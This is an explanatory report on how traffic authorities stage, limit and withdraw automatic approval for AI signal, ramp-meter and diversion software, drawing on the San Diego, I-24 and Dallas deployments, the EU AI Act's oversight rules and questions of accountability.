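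| The controller at a junction | Flash until a technician resets or repairs them | A fault message that never arrives because the link is down too |
| The power supply | Run on a battery for some hours if they have one, then go dark | The same missing message |

Drivers may notice little at first when a signal falls back to its stored timings. But those timings may be years old if adaptive software has been adjusting the junction and nobody has updated them. Coordination between signals can also decay as their clocks drift. If one controller's clock gains a second a day on its neighbour's, a 22-second offset will be wrong by 11 seconds, half its intended value, after 11 days without a correction.

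A failure during a response plan is more dangerous. Suppose the network fails while a sign is directing drivers along Harbour Road. The signals may return to their ordinary timings after a few minutes, while the sign keeps showing its last message. The diverted traffic then arrives at signals that are no longer set for it. San Diego's tests checked that devices went back to normal when the system ended an event, but an authority should also test what happens if the connection breaks before the system can send the command to do so.

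The remedy is to put an expiry time in every command and have the device itself enforce it. A sign might go blank after 15 minutes unless the centre renews the message, while the signals on the detour keep their special timings a little longer so that drivers already on it can get through. The expiry time also prevents a delayed command from taking effect too late. Without it, a ramp meter that was offline at 5.30 might reconnect at 6.40 and carry out a command for a crash cleared half an hour earlier.

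Under approve on timeout, a network failure can produce an approval. A city whose connection is down cannot object, and if the system starts the timer when it sends a request, it will record the city's approval of a plan the city never received. The timer should start only when the other control room's software confirms that the request has arrived. If no confirmation comes, the system should treat the city's devices as unavailable.

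Screens need a similar safeguard. Each reading should show how old it is, and the map should grey out anything older than a few minutes. The recommending software should regularly signal that it is still running, so that an alarm sounds if it fails. Otherwise, operators may think it has no recommendations to make.

After years of automatic control, operators may also have little practice running the signals by hand. An authority can switch the software off for an hour on an ordinary weekday, with engineers ready to restore it. This gives operators practice and shows whether the stored timings still suit the traffic. The first few drills should avoid rush hour, but if the authority never tests the fallback at a busy time, it will find out how well it works then only during a real outage.

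## Extending and withdrawing automatic authority

An authority can limit the harm from undiscovered faults by giving software control in stages and deciding beforehand under what conditions to withdraw it. San Diego's agencies extended their system's powers over more than two years, and Dion and Skabardonis recorded the plan and many of the changes that followed.

### The first six months in San Diego

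The system went live in March 2013, a year before its official start. For two months, operators received notifications of events and could look at the devices involved, but had nothing to approve. In May and June they practised approving requests, but the system sent no commands to devices on the street. In July and August it began to change real devices, and operators still reviewed and approved each request.

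Notifications are enough to test whether the system finds real events. Practice approvals test whether requests reach someone who answers in time, so they can supply the response rates an authority needs to choose a timeout setting. They are a poor test of how carefully operators check requests, because operators know a wrong answer will have no effect.

The steps could have been taken in a better order. Operators had their in-depth training, a two-hour session, in late May or early June, after the practice approvals had begun. The final tests of the connections to each agency's devices ran from October 2013 to February 2014, after the two months of live commands. An authority that copies this approach should test the connections first, because even a carefully approved command can go to the wrong ramp meter.

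### Planned stages and confirmed changes

For the period after the official start in March 2014, the agencies drew up a four-month plan:

| Stage | Minimum predicted cut in delay | Approval | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 25% | Deny on timeout | No limits listed |
| Phase 1 | Lower | Approve on timeout | Each city's signals separately; ramp meters at peak times only |
| Phase 2 | Lower again | Approve on timeout | Signals coordinated across agencies |
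| Phase 3 | Unchanged | Automatic | As before, but Caltrans operators review sign messages |
| Phase 4 | Possibly adjusted | Automatic | As in phase 3 |
| Phase 5 | Unchanged | Automatic | Ramp meters off-peak too, depending on public and media awareness; two-screen sign messages |

Phase 3 is the best-designed step because it introduces automatic approval without changing the threshold. If results got worse, the agencies would have a good idea why. Phase 1 lowers the threshold and also reverses whether silence counts as approval, so a bad month could have come from either change.

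The record of what the agencies did is less clear. Dion and Skabardonis date the switch to approval on timeout and each cut in the threshold, but their list of changes does not include automatic approval or off-peak ramp metering. They do write in their summary that the agencies gradually introduced "automated response capabilities", and that the system could carry out plans either automatically or after approval. The Federal Highway Administration later described San Diego's system as "mostly automated", with minimal manual intervention.

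Some form of automatic approval therefore existed, but it is unclear when it began and which devices it covered. "Automated" may also not mean what it meant in phase 3. USDOT described plans under approve on timeout as "automatically implemented after the timeout period", although operators still had a chance to object. These uncertainties limit San Diego's value as a precedent for removing the approval step.

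### From 25% to 6%

The agencies cut the minimum score for using a plan from 25% to 18% on 7 May 2014, and to 8% two weeks later. They cut it to 7% in March 2015 and 6% in May 2015, long after the four-month plan should have ended.

Two rows from their table of events illustrate how the system worked under different thresholds:

| Period | Events in Caltrans' own system | Congestion events found by the new system | Events that led to planning | Evaluations, including doing nothing | Minimum score |
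|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–14 November 2014 | 55 | 39 | 19 | 138 | 8% |
| 2–15 May 2015 | 144 | 166 | 39 | 209 | 6% |

The May period is twice as long, so the system planned responses at almost the same weekly rate in both. This is expected, because the threshold affects which plans go ahead, not how many the system prepares. The table does not count the plans that went ahead, but according to the Federal Highway Administration, the agencies used only 17 during the whole demonstration period, fewer than the number of events that led to planning in the November week alone.

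Few plans scored high enough to go ahead. The choice of corridor may have contributed. During major incidents, Caltrans could let solo drivers use the I-15 toll lanes for free. Dion and Skabardonis think this probably made detours along city streets worthwhile less often. A plan also had to improve a percentage calculated over a large area, much of which it might not affect.

Some team members resisted going below 6% because they feared disrupting the corridor. A plan predicted to save 3% still puts signals through a transition, changes the queues at ramps and gives drivers another message to read.

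### Calibration or a lower standard

The early cuts can reasonably be defended as calibration. The agencies cannot learn whether plans work if almost none can meet the threshold, and USDOT reported that the team was adjusting the score so that more plans could be used and measured. But the 18% threshold lasted only 14 days, which is hardly long enough for results from the street to have justified the move to 8%, so the agencies must have relied mainly on the scores themselves.

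The later cuts to the threshold may have lowered the standard less than they appear to, because in June 2014 the agencies enlarged the area used to score aggressive responses. For example, a plan that saves 80 of 1,000 person-hours of delay scores 8. If the larger area has 1,250 person-hours of delay and the plan saves nothing on the added roads, its score falls to 6.4 although it saves the same amount of time. The threshold would then have to fall somewhat to keep the standard the same.

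Forecast errors give more reason for concern. Suppose an incident has five candidate plans, none of which would make any real difference, and their forecasts have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points. The chance that at least one plan reaches the threshold by luck is about 11% if the threshold is 8 points, 18% if it is 7 and 29% if it is 6. At 25 points, the chance is practically zero. Because the system selects the plan with the highest score, it also tends to select the one whose benefit was most overestimated.

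To find out whether 6% was too low, the agencies would have to compare predicted savings with real ones. If plans predicted to cut delay by 6% to 8% really cut it by about that much, the threshold was well calibrated, but if they saved nothing on average, the agencies had weakened the standard. Nobody can observe what would have happened without a plan, so the best test would be to use borderline plans in a random half of cases and compare delay between the two halves. If delay after similar incidents typically varies by 30%, the test would need nearly 600 incidents to detect a 7% saving reliably.

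San Diego had far fewer. The evaluators did not compare field data from before and after because there were too few activations and comparable incidents. They relied on simulation, which estimated savings of 250 to 1,300 person-hours in a peak period when a plan was active. But they used Aimsun, the same software that scored the plans in live operation. If it overestimated how many drivers follow a diversion sign, the same error could have made a plan look good in both the live scoring and the evaluation.

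The cut to 8% was probably sensible, but the evidence for the last two cuts, to 7% and 6%, is thin. Lowering a threshold to gather evidence can be reasonable if a useless plan does little harm, but the agencies should decide in advance what result would make them raise it again. Every change on San Diego's list lowered the threshold. The review meetings had become monthly by December 2014, before the last two cuts.

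### I-24's trial without control

The Tennessee team tested its learned speed-limit policy on live traffic data before letting it control any signs. From at least 1 January to 8 March 2024, the policy received readings from the I-24 detectors and chose limits that drivers never saw. Zhang and colleagues report that they repeatedly watched its behaviour, refined the algorithm and its safety guards, and ran it again until they were satisfied.

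Such a trial can cover many decisions quickly. At the rate recorded after launch, the policy would have made more than 12 million choices in those 67 days. The trial also included real unexpected slowdowns. The team identified 546 between 1 January and 20 June, and about 210 of them would have occurred during the trial if they were evenly spread.

The method suits speed limits better than diversions. Engineers can check whether a speed limit would have warned drivers before they reached a queue, even though it was not displayed and so could not slow anyone down. But if a diversion message is not displayed, it sends no traffic onto the detour, so the trial cannot test whether the detour could have handled the extra traffic. San Diego's practice approvals had the same limitation.

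Each later version of Tennessee's software is also tested on live data for about a month, then put through a checklist of responses while connected to the control centre's own software. Once a version is in use, a separate copy of the live system helps the team spot and fix disruptions. By December 2024 the team had taken 16 releases through this process. However, "satisfied" is a loose standard, and a team under pressure to launch can persuade itself that the standard has been met. A pass mark set before the trial, such as a maximum share of missed slowdowns, is harder to relax unnoticed.

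### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an authority has reviewed every action in a class and found no harmful outcome in $n$ independent cases. If the true chance of harm is $p$ each time, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this at 5% gives an upper bound on $p$ with 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 cases with no harmful outcome, the upper bound on the rate of harmful outcomes is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone cannot establish that. If there is one harmful outcome, the same bound requires about 470 cases instead of 300.

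Whether a 1% rate of harmful outcomes is acceptable depends on how serious the harm is and how often the software acts. The invented Mill Road class, which lengthens greens at three junctions, allows at most nine uses per weekday, or about 2,250 a year. At a 1% rate, about 22 of those uses would cause harm, which a city could tolerate if the harm were a longer queue on a side street but not if it were a crash.

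At nine uses a day, the class could produce 300 cases in 34 weekdays. These cases would not be independent, because a broken detector or a wet afternoon can affect all nine uses in a day. If all uses on the same day always have the same outcome, the city has only 34 independent cases, and the bound is about 9%. All 34 days could also fall in the school holidays. The city should therefore count days or incidents as well as actions, and make sure the sample includes term time, bad weather and dark evenings.

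The same caution applies to I-24, where most of the 12 million choices were made about nearly the same traffic as 30 seconds earlier. For warnings of unexpected slowdowns, the relevant number is closer to 210, so even a perfect record in the trial would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below about 1.4%.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every harmful outcome. If they detect only half, 300 apparently clean cases give an upper bound of 2% on the rate of harm.

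### Rare plans

Seventeen clean uses would give a bound of about 16%. Even at 17 uses a year, San Diego would have needed nearly 18 years to reach 300. The 17 uses also involved more than one plan. The Federal Highway Administration points out that large incidents are unlikely to recur at exactly the same place and time. USDOT found the system most helpful for major crashes, sporting events and bad weather, so the most useful plans will also take the longest to build up a record.

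Simulation can test a rarely used plan in many situations. *Integrated Corridor Management Analysis, Modeling, and Simulation for the Interstate 15 Corridor* (Alexiadis, 2016) describes how to group past days and incidents into clusters, then simulate representatives of the most frequent and most disruptive clusters. An authority could test a diversion plan against each cluster and reject the plan if it fails badly in any of them. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Agencies that manage multimodal transportation corridors can use AMS methodology* (2018), San Diego used performance measures from simulation to refine its response plans.

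However, 300 simulated successes cannot replace 300 real ones in the formula. If the model overestimates how many drivers will follow a sign, all 300 runs contain that error. The simulated system may also differ from the one in use. Alexiadis notes that agencies may fail to introduce some strategies, or introduce them differently because of technical problems. Simulation is therefore much more useful for finding reasons to keep an approval gate than for proving that an authority can remove it.

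Operators' recorded decisions can reveal information the software lacks. Suppose an authority replays 40 past requests that would have fallen into a proposed class and finds that operators approved 37 and refused three. The three refusals deserve the most attention. If an operator refused one because of roadworks that are now in the incident log, the authority can add a precondition to the class that excludes them. If another was refused because of a burst main that only the operator had heard about, no precondition would have helped. The 37 approvals are weaker evidence because an operator can approve a bad plan, and any that were given automatically when a timer expired should not count.

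Automatic status would also save very little work for rare plans. Reviewing 17 plans a year at three minutes each takes less than an hour. The only real gain would be speed, and an authority can get much of that by agreeing on the plan's content beforehand and alerting the operator early. It can also treat frequently used parts of a plan separately. For example, it might give a detour's signal timings automatic approval on ordinary busy afternoons, while still requiring an operator to approve the sign that sends motorway traffic there.

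The Federal Highway Administration is similarly cautious. It says that starting with a phase that relies on people is increasingly popular, and that heavily automated systems need more research and testing.

### When to withdraw authority

A class that has earned automatic approval can stop deserving it overnight. The authority should write the triggers for withdrawal into the class, so that nobody has to argue about them during a bad evening. For Mill Road, they might be:

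| Trigger | Immediate effect | What restores automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | The new version only makes recommendations, while the old one stays in control if it is still sound | A month on live data, and a replay of past cases in which an engineer has explained every difference |
| Sensor loss | Automatic changes stop at every junction that relies on the sensor | A full day of readings that agree with neighbouring sensors |
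| Roadworks | Automatic changes stop on the affected streets before work begins | The end of the works and an engineer's check of the lanes and detectors |
| Rise in cancellations | After six cancellations in the last 100 uses, every request goes to an operator | The class's owner has found and dealt with the cause |
| Expiry date | The class lapses | The owner approves a new definition |

Withdrawal should be automatic, but a person should decide whether to restore authority. Otherwise, a sensor that fails every few minutes could repeatedly switch automatic authority for a class of actions on and off.

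Sensor loss is easy to miss when software fills the gaps. The I-24 system interpolates missing readings before the policy uses them. This is sensible for a brief dropout, but it means the policy receives plausible numbers even when sensors aren't reporting. The trigger for withdrawing automatic authority should therefore depend on how many readings are real and how long the others have been missing.

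The limit for cancellations also needs some calculation. If operators normally cancel 2% of the automatic changes, six or more cancellations in 100 changes would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If something goes wrong and the rate rises to 8%, a limit of six would be reached about four times in five. This check depends on operators paying attention. If cancellations fall to zero after months at 2%, the actions may have improved or operators may have stopped looking, and the owner should find out which.

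An expiry date is especially useful for learned software. Katsafanas (2021), in *Decision support system (DSS) automation for integrated corridor management (ICM)*, warned that machine-learning models may do worse on live data than on the data they were built for, and asked how often they need retraining. The proposed study did not get funding. Until that is known, a fixed review date is a reasonable substitute. San Diego, for a different purpose, scheduled its trial of responses to low-impact events to end after three months.

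When a traffic authority withdraws an AI's permission to make continuous adjustments automatically, it has to fall back on something else that runs without approval, such as a stored timing plan or simpler software it already trusts. There are far too many of these decisions to send each one to an operator.

Authority may also end for reasons unrelated to safety. The agencies in Dallas had intended to use plans automatically once operators trusted the recommendations. After a year, they stopped running the decision support software, partly because its data model was expensive to maintain. Operators had learned which plans the software would recommend under which conditions, and they still use many of those plans by hand. They could do this because people had taken part in the decisions throughout, and it might have been much harder in a control room that had automated everything from the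 start.

### Rollback

Rollback means returning devices and software to their previous state. To roll back a signal, the system cancels the special timings, returns to the stored plan and checks that the controller has made the change. To roll back a software update, engineers reinstall the old version with its settings. If San Diego had gone back to an earlier scoring method but kept the newer threshold, it would have created an untested combination.

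Dion and Skabardonis advise against changing signal timing plans more than once every 15 minutes, so that each plan can take full effect without too much disturbance. It may therefore be better to let a merely useless plan run for the few minutes that remain than to roll it back immediately. But if the plan is sending traffic towards a crash, the operator should cancel it at once and accept the disruption.

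Even a perfect rollback does not clear the queue that has already formed. In the earlier example, where a second crash blocked a lane of Harbour Road, the diversion had left nearly 150 extra vehicles queueing there by 5.52 p.m. If the sign goes blank then and no more diverted drivers arrive, the road can clear only 100 more vehicles an hour than it receives while the lane is blocked, so the extra queue lasts until about 7.20. Stopping the diversion at 5.45 would have ended the queue by about 6.45, so the seven-minute delay added 35 minutes of queueing.

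For the same reason, a manual rollback should switch off the sign before it returns the signals on the detour to their ordinary timings.

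## Who is responsible, and what the law requires

San Diego's agencies could lower a threshold or change how the system treated a lack of response because each had already agreed to let a shared system use its equipment. This permission has to come from whoever has authority over the device. A city can let software change its own signals, but it can't authorise a message on the state's motorway sign, and the software supplier can't authorise either action.

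### Who can create an auto-approval class

Part of the decision is technical. In the invented Mill Road class, where software lengthens greens at three junctions, an engineer should choose the queue length that triggers a change and check that pedestrians still have time to cross. How much green the side streets can lose in a day is partly a political question, because it determines who waits so that others can move. A council can choose between a daily limit of 3 minutes and one of 54 minutes without knowing how a signal controller works, but it would add little by reviewing the detector settings.

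In San Diego, city engineers and public works directors advised the regional association's Transportation Committee, which dealt with policy, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Managers from all the partners also attended a monthly project meeting. The managers at that meeting could reasonably approve a change to a timer, but elected officials should decide on a rule for diverting traffic past schools, because parents can vote them out.

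An elected body can also approve too much at once. When the board in Monterey County voted for a five-year pilot of adaptive signals, it in effect accepted every timing change the software would make during the pilot. Such a vote protects residents better if it limits what the software may change and sets a date for reporting the results.

### Permission to use another agency's devices

The San Diego partners began with a project charter and separate memoranda of understanding, which covered cooperation in general terms. During design, the agencies recorded their operational agreements in further memoranda, which became the basis for the operational framework for using each agency's assets. The Federal Highway Administration's timeline shows the partners working on the framework from April to December 2011, more than a year before the system went live.

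The framework let the shared system use a city's signals, but the city kept its own control software and could still withdraw a signal.

Dallas built on an existing cooperative agreement covering traffic technology across the region. The operating agencies then jointly wrote an operations and maintenance manual and proposed the response plans. The transit agency did not run the cities' signals, so its coordinator's authority to choose a plan came from these agreements.

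The plan for a later project, on the I-210 motorway near Los Angeles, divided the roles more explicitly. A corridor manager would oversee the whole response but have authority only over their own agency. Operators would accept or reject recommendations where automated control was not available. A technical committee would assess requests to change the system, and a steering committee would handle legal and funding matters.

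Public examples of such rules are scarce, and the Federal Highway Administration had to infer some of the ones in Dallas. It warns that agencies relying on a contact list and unwritten roles risk confusion about who does what. For a class of automatically approved actions, the agreement should at least establish who can change a shared setting, how quickly an agency can withdraw, and who investigates and pays after a crash. Control over shared settings matters because definitions can change, as San Diego's definition of "low impact" did.

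### When EU law treats traffic AI as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main safety requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set two conditions for this category. The AI must perform a safety function, and the user must be a road authority or transport-system operator that a member state has identified as a critical entity under a separate law on resilience. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway".

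A national road authority is more likely to meet the second condition than a small city is. An authority does not have to tell its software supplier that it has critical status, so residents may not be able to find out whether the rules cover their signals.

The safety condition is harder to apply. The draft treats AI as high-risk if it monitors traffic and adjusts signals accordingly, because it can limit physical harm. The draft excludes an analytics platform that helps optimise traffic flow but does not directly trigger changes on the street.

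Two months after the Commission published the draft, lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the provider, usually the company that develops the system, determines its purpose. To qualify as a safety component, the system must be meant to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not qualify. A supplier could therefore argue that its signal software is meant only to reduce delay, although the software controls the same lights as the system in the Commission's high-risk example.

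The argument would not always succeed. A city that buys such software and uses it to protect the back of a queue has given the software a safety purpose. Under Article 25 of the Act, a user that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

Fixed guards could help the supplier's case, however. Under the draft, it matters whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A conflict monitor can do so, but only when the harm would come from conflicting green signals.

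If a critical entity in the EU used systems like those in earlier sections, the likely results would be:

| System | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A retiming tool with no connection to the signals, like Green Light | Not high-risk | It provides analysis and triggers nothing |
| Software that recommends a diversion and carries it out after approval | Unclear | A person decides, but the software then sends the commands |
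| AI that adjusts signals by itself | High-risk in the draft, open to dispute since July | The supplier may have designed it solely for efficiency |
| Learned speed limits that warn drivers of a queue, as on I-24 | High-risk | Their purpose includes preventing crashes |

The second row matters most for approval gates. Under the draft, requiring a person to approve the output is not enough on its own to keep a supplier's software out of the high-risk class. An exemption for preparatory tasks does not cover software that produces a specific recommendation. But the analytics example depends on whether software directly triggers a change, which an approval gate can determine.

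The draft's electricity examples also leave it unclear whether a traffic decision support system is included, because such a system resembles both an example the draft excludes and one it includes. The excluded software warns grid operators of an outage and was left out partly because it only adds to their options. The included software detects anomalies to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns.

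The final guidelines could resolve this. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, the day before the EU published the narrower definition. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. A city buying software in the meantime can avoid the dispute by writing the high-risk requirements into the contract, an option the draft mentions.

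### The dates

The amended Act has two starting dates for high-risk systems. The rules for Annex III, and so for road traffic, apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline the Parliament updated in October 2026. The National Law Review also lists critical infrastructure among the uses with this date. The rules for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules apply from 2 August 2028. This later date would matter to a traffic authority only if the AI was part of such a product, for example certain radio equipment.

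The law firm Steptoe notes that the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the rules on human oversight, logging and the duties of users. By October 2026 the EU had published only one of the technical standards meant to help providers comply. That standard covered quality management, so cities and suppliers still lacked an official one for human oversight.

### What Article 14 requires

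Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and can combine features built into the software with measures the user puts in place. The amended text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, but does not include approving every action.

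Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Lawmakers evidently chose not to require case-by-case approval for other uses, which is good evidence that a class of actions approved in advance can comply.

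The Mill Road class would meet some of the five requirements as written but not all:

| What the overseer must be able to do | The Mill Road class |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice faults | Only if operators know the class's limits and can see when it is acting |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Needs training, since operators receive no request that might make them stop and think |
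| Interpret the output correctly | Needs a clear display, such as "6 seconds added at Union Street, 11 minutes left" |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | An operator can end the change early |
| Stop the system in a safe state | The signal returns to its stored plan |

The first three rows show that the class definition also needs an entry for who watches the class while it runs and what they see on screen. Otherwise, the operator can cancel a change but may not know that it is happening.

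Article 14 also requires oversight while the system is in use, so a committee's advance approval does not count as that oversight. The Mill Road class ends at 8 p.m., which suits a city whose control room is staffed only during the day. The same class would be hard to defend at 2 a.m. with nobody on duty. A city could argue that an 8-second change with a 15-minute limit needs less supervision than a diversion, and that an on-call engineer with remote access is enough. That seems reasonable for signal timing, as long as the engineer gets an alarm when something goes wrong. No court will have applied these requirements before December 2027, so a stricter reading remains possible.

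Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers that suit a class of actions approved in advance. One person watches the system in real time and can stop it, others review results over longer periods and can redesign it, and a compliance officer enforces legal and contractual duties. Advance approval moves much of the work from the operator to the engineer who reviews the class. The operator is still needed to stop faults as they happen, because the engineer reviews results too late to do so.

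Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, recommend sorting tasks by risk. AI would have full autonomy over routine, low-risk tasks, while people would supervise its proposals for moderate-risk tasks and make the final decision on high-risk ones. This rule fits signal timing and diversions fairly well, but it fails for England's queue warnings, where the risk is high and waiting for an operator would be dangerous.

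Approval on timeout can satisfy Article 14 if an operator is present and has enough time to object. It is much harder to justify when the control room is empty, because nobody is there to disregard or override the recommendation.

### Logs and the duties of the road authority

Under Article 26(2), the authority that uses a high-risk system, which the Act calls the deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to the compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. An operator who has to find a supervisor before cancelling a plan would arguably lack that authority. San Diego's two-hour training session might prepare someone to confirm an event, but it seems short for judging a diversion across 15 signals.

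Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for a class that the authority reviews once a year, because half the evidence could be gone by the time of the review. An automatic log may also show what the software did without showing who created the class or why. The authority should store the class definition and its approval with the log, and keep all three at least until the class has expired and the time for legal claims has passed.

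### Rules in the United States

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It presumes that AI is high-impact when it controls safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, and it lists traffic control systems as an example. Agencies must test such AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and provide human oversight. The memorandum binds federal agencies, so it does not apply to signals run by a city or state, but a city could copy the requirements into its own policy.

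States can go further. Montana's Right to Compute Act, also from 2025, covers critical infrastructure facilities that AI controls wholly or in part. Whoever deploys the AI must write a reasonable risk management policy that considers recognised standards. A city in Montana would first have to establish whether its traffic signals meet the act's definition of such a facility. Even if they do, the act leaves the city to decide which actions need an operator's approval.

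Voluntary guidance from December 2025 is closer to the daily work of a control room. Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, which includes signal controllers and ramp meters. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety and to design systems that fail safely. They also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions, which supports putting a fixed filter between a language model and a signal.

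None of these documents authorizes or forbids a city to create an auto-approval class. A city's power to do so depends mainly on state law, its own rules and its agreements with neighbours.

### Who takes the blame

Suppose a state's system asks a city to approve diverting motorway traffic onto Harbour Road. The city's operator is on the phone to the ambulance service about another crash, and the timer runs out. The system logs an approval from the city and diverts the traffic onto Harbour Road, where a driver hits a cyclist beside the queue.

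The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the operator's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system and the organisation behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened. Gaube and colleagues also criticise badly designed oversight for giving people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

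Written instructions can make this worse. The privacy association IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* points out that if an AI system causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the instructions. An operator with 75 seconds for a check that takes three minutes cannot follow a manual that requires a thorough check of every recommendation, and after a crash the manual becomes evidence against them.

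If the record named no people, the city could blame the supplier, the supplier could blame the detector data, and the cyclist might never get an explanation. Liu and Xu argue that the behaviour of AI must be traceable to people, and that accountability breaks down if people give up control completely. But they do not think an operator needs to be in constant control. In the philosophical account they draw on, someone can be responsible for an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. A road authority that designs a class of actions carefully, and changes it when the results are bad, could meet both conditions without approving any use individually.

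The charge and the reply can both be right if the named person could have changed the outcome. That person must explain the decision and correct what went wrong, but whether they deserve blame depends on what they knew and could do at the time.

Responsibility for the approval by timeout depends on what the operator was doing. An operator who saw the request, had time to check it and ignored it shares the responsibility. The operator who was on the phone had no real chance to object, so most of the responsibility lies with the managers who chose approve on timeout and left one person to handle both the phone and the requests. Both agencies accepted the setting, so the record should name the person at each agency who agreed to it. If the log does not mark the approval as a timeout, an investigator may at first assume that the operator made the decision and ask them to defend it.

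Operators are not asked to approve individual actions within a pre-approved class. If such a change on Mill Road contributes to a crash, the operator should be responsible only for what they could see and stop, for example if they left a fault alarm unanswered for ten minutes. The class's owner is responsible for its limits. If the software went beyond those limits, investigators should look at the supplier and whoever maintained the guard that should have blocked the command.

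Advance approval makes responsibility easier to trace, because someone had time to consider the class of actions and signed it. But the owner can also be blamed for things they had little control over. For example, the signal operations manager may have approved the Mill Road class because the council wanted shorter queues, after the council had cut the budget for detector repairs. The record should therefore include any objections from engineers and the name of whoever overruled them. The owner also needs the power to suspend the class without waiting for the council's next meeting, or they would have to answer for harm they couldn't stop.
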